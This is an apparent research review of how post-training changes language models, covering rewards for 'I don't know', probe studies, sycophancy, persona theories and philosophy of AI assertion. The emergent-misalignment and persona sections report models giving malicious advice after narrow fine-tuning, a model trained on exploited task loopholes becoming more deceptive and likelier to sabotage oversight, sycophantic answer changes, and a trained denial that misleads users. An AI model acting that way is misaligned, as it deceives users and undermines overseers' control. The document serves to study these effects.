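Fine-tuning could teach a base model to say "I don't know" where it would otherwise invent a date. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because of how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then has some chance of earning a point, and admitting ignorance has none. Taking points away for errors changes this. The table gives the average number of points for answering, compared with 0 for "I don't know":

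| Chance that the answer is right | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 point | Errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

A guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 = +0.3 points if wrong answers lose no points, and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if each loses one point. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A penalty of 1 point makes this threshold 50%, a penalty of 3 makes it 75%, and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%.

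Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Scoring this way can rank a model higher even when it makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly every question and was wrong on more than three quarters of them. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and give no answer if the two attempts disagreed. This reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced the share of questions answered correctly, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject the method.

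"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

A published test doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can favour guessing only through developers' choices, such as which version to keep and which training data to use. RLVR favours guessing much more directly when it uses the same scoring rule, rewarding only correct answers, because each update then strengthens lucky guesses but never "I don't know".

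### A reward that leaves room for "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested the obvious remedy. They trained models on factual questions with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that also received documents from a search:

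| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the two-valued reward is more accurate than the TruthRL model. But if each error subtracts a point, the TruthRL model scores higher, with 37.2 points per 100 questions against 20.8. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the two-valued model was wrong nearly every time, while the TruthRL model said "I don't know" 84.5% of the time.

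A model can learn when to say "I don't know" because the training method strengthens sampled answers whose reward is above the average for that question. "I don't know" earns 0, so training strengthens it when the average reward is negative, which happens on questions where the model's wrong answers outnumber its right ones. The method needs no separate measure of the model's confidence, because the sampled answers already provide one.

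Raising the reward for "I don't know" should make a model guess only when it is more likely to be right. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. As predicted, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%.

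Wei and colleagues trained on one collection of questions, but errors also fell on three others and on school mathematics. The training sometimes lowered accuracy too. Without search results, a Qwen model's average accuracy over the four factual collections fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, so it had stopped answering some questions that it could have got right. The method also needs reference answers. If one of them repeats a common myth, the model earns more reward for stating the myth confidently than for admitting doubt.

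### What a guessing rate measures

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how readily models guess. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on this test in April 2026 and had a hallucination rate of 86%.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a knowledgeable model can have a high rate and still make fewer errors overall than one with a lower rate. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37% of all the questions. A low rate doesn't necessarily make a model useful, since a model that always said "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%.

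A single rate like this can't show which part of a model's training led it to guess. TruthRL provides better evidence about causes because it compared training runs that differed only in the reward, though it used much smaller models.

### Less varied and less human answers

A reward can also reduce variety when several answers are equally acceptable. In the RLHF formula, answers with equal rewards keep their old proportions, but a low β magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose a model suggests two names for a cat equally often, and raters prefer one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts this preference into a reward difference of 0.2. At β = 0.1, the model that scores best under the formula suggests the favourite 88% of the time.

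*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base and fine-tuned models continue the same openings, and reports that fine-tuning makes the continuations less like ordinary human text. It measures this by how much exact wording the continuations share with a large reference corpus. This measure can detect an assistant style, but not whether the content is better or worse.

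In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour instead of style. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one transcript, a participant judging whether compound words exist in English correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejects "seaplane". Binz and colleagues gave models the transcripts and measured the probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses, so a good model of people had to assign substantial probability to such mistakes.

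Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, fine-tuned models nearly always predicted people less well than their base models did. The gaps were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

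Loss of variety is only part of the explanation. Binz and colleagues found that the models' most probable responses matched people's choices less often after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had changed which responses were most probable. If it had only made the same responses more probable, they would have matched as often as before. Giving the models details about a participant, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference.

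The gap was largest in language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's rules of thumb and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. On a reasoning problem that most people get wrong, a less human-like answer may be the right one. The test also favors base models because it scores models much as pretraining does, by the probability they give to what people produced.

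Fine-tuning can also make a model better at predicting human behaviour. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's responses in an earlier and smaller version of the collection, predicted behaviour in new experiments 0.28 standard deviations better than it did before fine-tuning. Its training examples included the participants' mistakes, so reproducing those mistakes lowered its loss.

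## How fine-tuning changes the model's internal workings

Different changes inside a model could make its outputs overconfident, less varied or more prone to guessing. Fine-tuning might change the information that the model's internal states carry. Or it might leave that information alone and change the readout, the later computation that turns it into an answer. Suppose a base model names Sydney as Australia's capital, although a probe can recover the correct answer, Canberra, from its internal states. Fine-tuning could correct the model's answer by changing only the readout.

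### What carries over from the base model

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as sarcasm or flattery. Marks and colleagues cite several studies, including one from 2024 by Kissane and colleagues, in which an autoencoder trained on the base model usually described the fine-tuned version well too. This suggests that fine-tuning does not replace the base model's features. Minder and colleagues found that under 1% of features were specific to the fine-tuned model. Such features often concern refusals, false information or the tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

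The mechanisms a model learns in pretraining also seem to carry over into fine-tuning. A 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues, cited in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), examined how models keep track of the things a text mentions and found that fine-tuning tends to strengthen existing mechanisms rather than create new ones.

This evidence may exaggerate the continuity. Marks and colleagues point out that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find them more often. Even a small share of new features could matter a great deal if those features determine when a model refuses a request.

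### Negated statements

Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six open base models, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters, and in their fine-tuned versions. One test used 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with one true and one false statement in each pair. Instead of counting right answers, Laubrock measured how well a model's preference for "True" over "False" separated the true statements from the false ones. The measure, called d′, comes from research on human perception:

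d′ = √2 × z(A)

A is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, and z converts that chance into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 is no better than guessing. At 1, the true statement scores higher 76% of the time, and at −1 only 24%. The maximum in this test is 4.54. A model that leans towards "False" on every statement can still have a high d′ if it leans that way less strongly for the true ones.

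| Model | Probe on the base model | Base model's answers | Fine-tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model. The Olmo 2 base model's answers reflected this information only weakly, and the Apertus base model gave more support to "True" on false statements than on true ones. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised Olmo 2's score to 3.36 and Apertus's to the maximum. The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable because these models gave "True" and "False" less than a third of their probability.

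Laubrock also trained probes on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied them to negated statements. The probes scored −1.28 in the Olmo 2 base model and −1.43 in Apertus, so they had evidently learned whether the city and country match. The base models' answers may have relied on the same association, though Laubrock did not check this for individual statements.

On assorted facts without negation, fine-tuning changed the answers much less. The Olmo 2 base model's answers already scored 1.79, close to the probe's 2.15. A better readout can't help much when the model doesn't represent the fact.

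### Locating the repair

To find out which layers the repair depended on, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. This works because both versions descend from the same base model. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the version after supervised fine-tuning, the answers were still perfect. With 12 base layers, d′ fell to 1.33, and with 16 it fell to −0.94, about as low as in the base model. The repair therefore depended mainly on layers 9 to 16, well before the final layers that produce the output.

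Laubrock then swapped internal states between the two versions at chosen positions in the prompt. In Apertus, swapping the states at the statement's own words had no effect at layer 16, although it should have transferred the improvement if fine-tuning had changed how the model represents the statement. The entire improvement came from the states at the words after the statement, which are just an instruction to answer in one word. Inserting these states into the base model raised d′ from −0.87 to the maximum.

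In Olmo 2, however, much of the repair first appeared in the model's states for the statement itself. Copying only these states from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already make good use of a better representation. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, which suggests that fine-tuning changed how Olmo 2 encodes a negated sentence regardless of the task. In Apertus, copying the same states never produced more than 23% of the improvement.

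The same improvement in answers can therefore come largely from a changed representation in one model and from later processing in another. The exchanges show where the difference is at a given layer, but not which computation produced it. By layer 16, the model's representations of the words after the statement already contain information from it.

### Judging who wrote a text

On another task, fine-tuning made the answers worse. Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written German texts of three kinds: students' chat messages, local newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Probes distinguished the human texts from the AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the articles and 3.70 for the summaries. Simple word counts did about as well, so the clues were not obscure.

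The models' answers were often close to or below chance, and fine-tuning lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. With the same prompt, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version. But when Laubrock tried two other prompts, d′ fell every time in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The measure also picks up faint preferences, since most models gave nearly every text in a collection the same answer.

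Fine-tuning also changed how strongly the models used background information. When the share of texts written by an AI rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal reasoner multiplies the odds of "AI" by 16. The base models typically multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4, while five of the six fine-tuned models multiplied them by at least 39. Part of this increase occurred because the fine-tuned models give more extreme probabilities in general.

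The training data may explain why fine-tuning repaired one judgment and damaged the other. Among the roughly 939,000 conversations used for Olmo 2's supervised fine-tuning, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. To test whether examples could set the direction of the readout, Laubrock fine-tuned the Olmo 2 base model on 20,000 of these conversations and about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news texts. In some runs the judgments were correct, and in others they were random. These are the resulting d′ values:

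| Texts | Correct judgments | Random judgments |
|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the results of probes on the texts themselves, so the examples had mainly taught the model to use information it already had. Its judgments of chats were reversed because some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. A probe trained on the base model's representations of news made the same mistake. Its scores for individual chats correlated with the answers of the models trained on correct judgments (rank correlation 0.68) but not with those of the models trained on random ones (0.04).

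Every label was correct, but training had selected for using the signs of AI authorship in news rather than for recognizing AI authorship in general. The experiment did not reproduce the decline caused by Olmo 2's official fine-tuning, which used far more data and updated every parameter, so it is still unknown why that fine-tuning caused the decline.

### Sycophantic answers and other falsehoods

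Fine-tuning can also change how a model's representations of different falsehoods relate to one another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models have many truth directions, some of which separate true from false for nearly every kind of statement and others for only one. The researchers tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also collected cases in which a model changed its answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise, such as a mathematics PhD, stated a different one.

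Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction could partly detect these sycophantic answers in base models. The probes scored 0.74 in two Llama base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the fine-tuned versions, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together still worked well on each of them in the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model. The information was therefore still present, but a probe trained on ordinary falsehoods could no longer detect much of it.

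Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why fine-tuned models are more sycophantic. This is uncertain because Huang and Cai found that, after the base stage, sycophancy rose in some model lineages and fell in others. Also, a model that changes its answer isn't necessarily being sycophantic, since an expert's opinion can be a good reason to reconsider.

Ying and colleagues tested whether a model uses these directions by editing the smaller Llama's internal states while it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

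### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly refines one character, the Assistant, a view they call the persona selection model. A language model can draw on the many characters it learned to imitate in pretraining, including real people, fictional villains and the AIs of science fiction. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

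In its strictest form, the idea is that fine-tuning works like updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose the example answers contain security flaws that the user did not ask for. With invented numbers for three possible characters, Bayes' rule gives:

| Character | Probability at first | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Probability after three such answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | 1% | 0.4% |
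| Careless | 1.9% | 20% | 55% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 45% |

The malicious character becomes 450 times as likely, so its other traits should become more common too. If the user had asked for insecure code, say for a security class, all three characters might comply equally often, in which case the answers would not be evidence of malice.

Some evidence for the account comes from models' internal states. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction along which the states for the Assistant differ from those for other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional kinds of people.

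### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtle mistakes led to slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

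Wang and colleagues also produced general misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate advice. A reward contains far less information than an example answer, so they infer that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

To look for such a representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's internal states for pretraining text. From its 2.1 million features, they picked ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning used something the model learned in pretraining. Training on just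 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

Bad training data does not always make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found little broad misalignment after training on data that people had written. A model trained to exploit flaws in real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Yu and colleagues found little loss of accuracy in models trained on wrong mathematics solutions. Those solutions were failed attempts at a right answer, whereas Wang and colleagues had instructed a model to write wrong ones. According to the persona account, failed attempts should cause less misalignment than deliberate errors because they are not evidence of bad intentions, but Yu and colleagues did not test for misalignment.

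The account is easier to fit to results afterwards than to test in advance. Most insecure code probably comes from careless programmers, so the account would also have fitted a model that only became careless.

### Changing only the training prompt

The persona account implies that training on the same answers should have different effects when the prompt gives a different reason for them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt and removing it after training. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on examples of insecure code, exploited loopholes in tasks and unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples.

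The effect depended on what the instruction meant. A prompt describing a model whose code often has subtle errors also worked on the insecure-code data, but a very similar prompt that did not mention errors had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. When the training examples had no added instruction, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French after the instruction was removed.

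In their explanation, which does not depend on characters, the instruction makes Spanish likely from the start, so training changes the model only slightly and puts little pressure on it to use Spanish elsewhere. Consistent with this, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training were better at preventing the model from learning it. The two explanations are compatible, since imagining a malicious character may be how the model makes a malicious answer likely.

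Other prompts can still trigger the unwanted behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. Misalignment returned even when the new instruction was harmless, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly when the internal states it produces are closer to those produced by the training prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording, so training had apparently tied the behaviour to a region of internal states rather than to one sentence.

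### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant explains a fine-tuned model's behaviour. Without the chat format, such models often act like base models. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", given on its own, as part of a programming notebook file, including the file's settings.

Another test fits less well with the idea that fine-tuned models only predict text, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to come from the user. In the user's message, a coin flip decided whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be asked to solve an easy probability problem (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The message stopped before the result, and the model had to continue it. It chose heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test,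 the fine-tuned model favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the model has goals of its own. At one end, it has none and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. At the other, it has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. In between, fine-tuning might build a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to imitate someone who lies about them, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The second character isn't lying, but the system still misleads the user.

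Some researchers expect fine-tuning to reuse characters the model learned in pretraining because this is a simple way to fit the training data, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses. But they acknowledge that reinforcement learning can also build goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Networks that start with random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so their skill can't come from imitating a character.

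The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that heavy reinforcement learning will give language models mechanisms that don't belong to a character (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). For example, a reasoning model can improve its results by proposing an answer, writing "wait", proposing another, and choosing the best. This requires mechanisms for avoiding repetition, comparing answers and deciding when to stop. A character can still affect which answers the model proposes and chooses. A robot with a friendly character would not kick a baby out of the way to reach a coffee machine. But the training corpus contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so a superintelligent model would have to go beyond every character it has learned, and the essay predicts that its values would develop differently from a person's.

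One reply to the essay is that the motives strengthened throughout training would probably persist, because nothing in the process would suddenly replace them. Experiments so far cannot settle this because they involve much less reinforcement learning than the essay discusses. Marks and colleagues did not find their account less useful in 2025, when developers greatly expanded fine-tuning, but they think it could become less useful as fine-tuning expands further.

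## Descriptive function, and the case that pretraining cannot confer it

A base model that writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has produced a false sentence, but whether it has made a mistake depends on what its sentences are for. A novelist who gives the same line to a bluffing character has made no mistake. Several philosophers think a base model's false sentences are similarly not mistakes, because nothing in pretraining gave its sentences the function of describing the world accurately.

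### Descriptions and directions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. Suppose both include butter, but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list, but the same change to the shopper's list wouldn't correct the shopper's mistake, which was buying the wrong thing.

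The detective's list has a descriptive function, which is to match what happened, so a mismatch is an error in the list. The shopping list has a directive function, which is to bring something about, so a mismatch is an error in the shopping. The words on the two lists are the same, so the difference comes from how people made and used the lists.

Ruth Millikan extends the distinction to signals that nobody designed, such as the dance of the honeybee. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains that the dance prompts other bees to respond, and does so through a correspondence between its features and the presence of nectar. If there is no nectar where the dance indicates, the dance has gone wrong. The dance is also directive, because its job includes getting other bees to fly there, and Millikan thinks many simple signals do both jobs at once. In human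 language, different kinds of sentence usually do the two jobs. On Millikan's account, statements have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, and commands have the function of producing compliance.

A bee does not need to understand its dance for the dance to have a descriptive function. Similarly, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system could have internal states that represent the world without having a mind or being conscious.

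A language model's output sentences and its internal states might both have descriptive functions, and an argument about one may fail for the other. For example, a spy's false report about troop positions is not meant to match the facts, though the spy's own belief about those positions should.

### The argument against base models

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions, and that models without fine-tuning fail this requirement. (They add a second requirement, about sanctions, which matters more for fine-tuned models.) Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, summarize the contrast they draw: a base model's outputs might function merely to be statistically probable, while the right fine-tuning could give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences. The argument can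 be set out in three premises:

1. The function of a disposition, and of what it produces, depends on what selection or learning kept the disposition for.
2. Pretraining keeps a disposition because its predictions match the corpus.
3. Matching the corpus is not the same as describing the world.

If all three are true, a base model's sentences may have the function of resembling the corpus text, but they don't have the function of describing the world.

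The first premise is the selected-effects account of function, applied to learning. The third is easiest to see when someone writes an imitation on purpose. A teacher might write a typical student essay, mistakes included, for new examiners to practise marking. The essay succeeds if it resembles what students write. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia, changing that to Canberra would make it more accurate but possibly a worse imitation.

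Williams uses the example of Poland's capital to distinguish the two standards. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a model that had not been retrained would still answer "Warsaw", as most people would. The model would fail, as those people would, if its task were to name capitals, but it would succeed if its task were to predict what people write. Its behaviour fits both descriptions, so Williams looks to its training history to decide between them. Pretraining would not have selected against a likely continuation for being false, so by that standard the base model's "Warsaw" would still be a success.

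In the example, the capital moves to Kraków after training has finished, so the move cannot change what training selected for. Similarly, when a border moves, a map goes out of date but still has the function of showing borders. The example shows what each function would imply, but the evidence about which function the model has comes from its training.

Grindrod supports the same conclusion with a more extreme case, a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model trained on a large body of text in this language would plausibly become good at predicting the next token and could write new passages that fit the patterns. Its sentences would describe nothing, even though it was trained by the same procedure that developers use for English.

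This shows that learning to predict text does not guarantee a descriptive function, but it may still produce one, since the same learning process can have different results with different material. People can memorize nonsense syllables and emergency phone numbers in the same way, yet the memorized phone numbers still belong to particular phones. English text, unlike Grindrod's language, depends on facts about the world. Extending the conclusion to English therefore requires the third premise, that training responds to how well predictions match the text and not to the facts behind it.

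### Functions inherited from a public language

Grindrod accepts that pretraining alone does not plausibly give a model the kind of function that theories of mental representation require, but thinks the relevant functions are those of sentences in a public language. On Millikan's view, words and grammatical forms have functions of their own. Speakers keep making statements because hearers often believe them, and hearers keep believing them because the beliefs are often true and useful. A later use of the same form inherits this function if the function helps explain why someone or something reproduced the form on that occasion.

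This condition rules out an ant whose track in the sand happens to spell a sentence. Grindrod thinks it also rules out a simple program that selects each word based only on the previous one. A large language model, however, has learned from a vast record of people using expressions for particular purposes. Those purposes shaped where the expressions appear, and so help explain which words the model produces. If this is right, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" has the usual function of a statement even when a base model produces it, and the first premise leaves out an important source of functions.

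Grindrod's argument gives a good reason to think that a base model's sentences mean something, but it is less clear that the argument makes a false sentence the model's error. When a character in a novel lies, the line has the grammatical form of a statement and inherits whatever function goes with that form, but the novelist has done nothing wrong by writing it. A base model that continues the novel with the same line has likewise done what pretraining shaped it to do. The sentence can therefore fail to perform its inherited function while the disposition that produced it works normally. If Butlin and Viebahn's requirement is to help distinguish systems that can assert from systems that merely reproduce assertions, it must demand more than an inherited function.

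Grindrod also acknowledges an important difference between language models and human speakers. An expression's function explains a model's output through a massive analysis of past usage, but it does not explain a person's choice of words that way.

### Board games and prompts with examples

According to the second premise, pretraining can select only for matching the corpus. But one function often serves another. Heart muscle contracts to pump blood, and it pumps blood to deliver oxygen. Something that helps a model match the corpus could likewise acquire a function of its own.

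Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this happens in formally constrained domains such as board games, though they put the point "more tentatively" than their case for fine-tuned models. A model that learns only to predict legal moves may develop internal states that track the position on the board. Training keeps these states because tracking the position helps the model predict the next move, so on the selected-effects account, tracking it is one of their functions. The editing experiments on Othello-GPT support the factual part of this argument.

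The argument is much stronger for the internal states than for the predicted moves. In Othello-GPT's corpus every move was legal, so training could not have distinguished a likely move from a legal one. If a chess corpus came from beginners who often moved their knights illegally, pretraining would strengthen predictions of those illegal moves, and the predictions would have the function of matching the transcript. Predicting where a beginner will wrongly put a knight still requires information about where the knight is, so pretraining would also favour an accurate record of the board, and that record would have the function of matching the position.

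Othello-GPT's training games were not played on a physical board, so the model tracked a position only in the abstract sense in which a printed chess problem has one. Its corpus was close to one of Grindrod's meaningless languages, since the tokens named squares only for the researchers. A model trained on a meaningless language might therefore also develop states whose function is to track the process that generated the text, but its sentences would still not be statements about that process.

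Grindrod reports Coelho Mollo and Millière's further suggestion that a prompt containing a worked example can give a model a new standard of correctness. Given "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Poland:", a base model should continue with the capital. Given "Australia: Sydney. Turkey: Istanbul. Brazil:", the likely continuation is São Paulo, because the examples are each country's largest city. If the heading above the second list were "Capitals of the world", São Paulo might still be likelier than Brasília. The model follows the standard that the text suggests, whether or not it is the true one. Reading a prompt also leaves the parameters unchanged, so no disposition persists because it met the new standard.

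Developers also choose between training recipes partly by how well the resulting models answer factual questions. This selects for truth, but like other choices between recipes, it is too coarse to explain much about particular answers.

### The octopus and enriched uranium

Williams describes a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that raises a related doubt about text-only training. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and answers one islander in place of the other. Its replies about coconuts may seem sensible, but Bender and Koller think it has no way of connecting the word "coconut" to coconuts.

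Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people are often in much the same position. Most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium and know about it only through testimony, meaning what others have said or written. Their thoughts and statements are still about uranium. People who perceive and act on the world wrote the corpus, so it carries traces of that world. Even word order can carry them, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a language model is one more link in a chain of testimony.

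This view is consistent with the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, which Grindrod applies to language models. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who can recognize the thing named and add new information about it, from the consumers, who only rely on what others have contributed. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" and can still use it to refer to Aristotle. On Grindrod's view, language models are consumers of every name they use.

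Williams is more doubtful about the chain from words to things. People often write about what is absent, past, merely possible, false or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a serious problem if each use of a word has to indicate its object. It matters less for general facts, because the habit of mentioning uranium together with radioactivity reflects a fact about uranium even if none of the writers has uranium nearby.

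But something can carry information about the world without having the function of doing so, as smoke does about fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and require both a connection to the world and a suitable history of selection. They call the connection the easiest part of their case, "given how abundant such relations are". The uranium example therefore answers the objection that a model trained only on text can't be connected to anything else. It doesn't refute the third premise, because a model could be connected to the facts through the corpus and still have only the function of matching the corpus.

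The comparison with testimony also leaves out how people learn from each other. Someone who finds a source unreliable can stop believing it, and someone who acts on a false belief may suffer for it. Pretraining can teach a model to expect errors in some kinds of text, but it rewards the model for predicting those errors where they are likely.

A defender of base models might answer that facts cause the text and the text causes the updates, so the facts are among the causes of what the model learned. Nicholas Shea's account of the frog counts against this answer, even though it appeals to more than whatever triggers the tongue. Frogs kept snapping because it brought them food. In pretraining, matching the text plays the role of the food, since a false continuation that matches lowers the loss as much as a true one would. The facts behind the text are more like the pond where the flies hatched.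 The frogs would not have survived without the pond, but snapping does not have the function of responding to ponds.

### Real geography as a means to prediction

This reply is stronger when applied to a model's sentences than to its internal states. Accurate information can help a model predict what a writer who knows little geography will write, just as it helps with a character who lies. Williams points out that a model could predict a likely mistake by starting from the actual capitals and then adjusting its answer away from them. An internal state would then have the function of matching real geography, even though the output's function was only to be probable.

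Goldstein and Levinstein also argue from loss minimization that language models have internal representations. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, and information about the world can lower it. Similarly, natural selection favoured eyesight because it helped animals survive and reproduce, but that is no reason to deny that visual states have the function of matching an animal's surroundings. Something can therefore have a descriptive function even if it was selected for serving a goal other than truth, such as reproduction.

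Whether a particular model works this way has to be tested, because it might instead rely directly on which names people put together. Williams proposes an experiment using cases where geography and word use differ. "Australia" may often occur with "Sydney", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos", although neither city is the capital. Researchers could edit a model's internal states to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which edit improves its performance more. For a base model, better performance would have to mean giving more probability to likely text, not giving more true answers.

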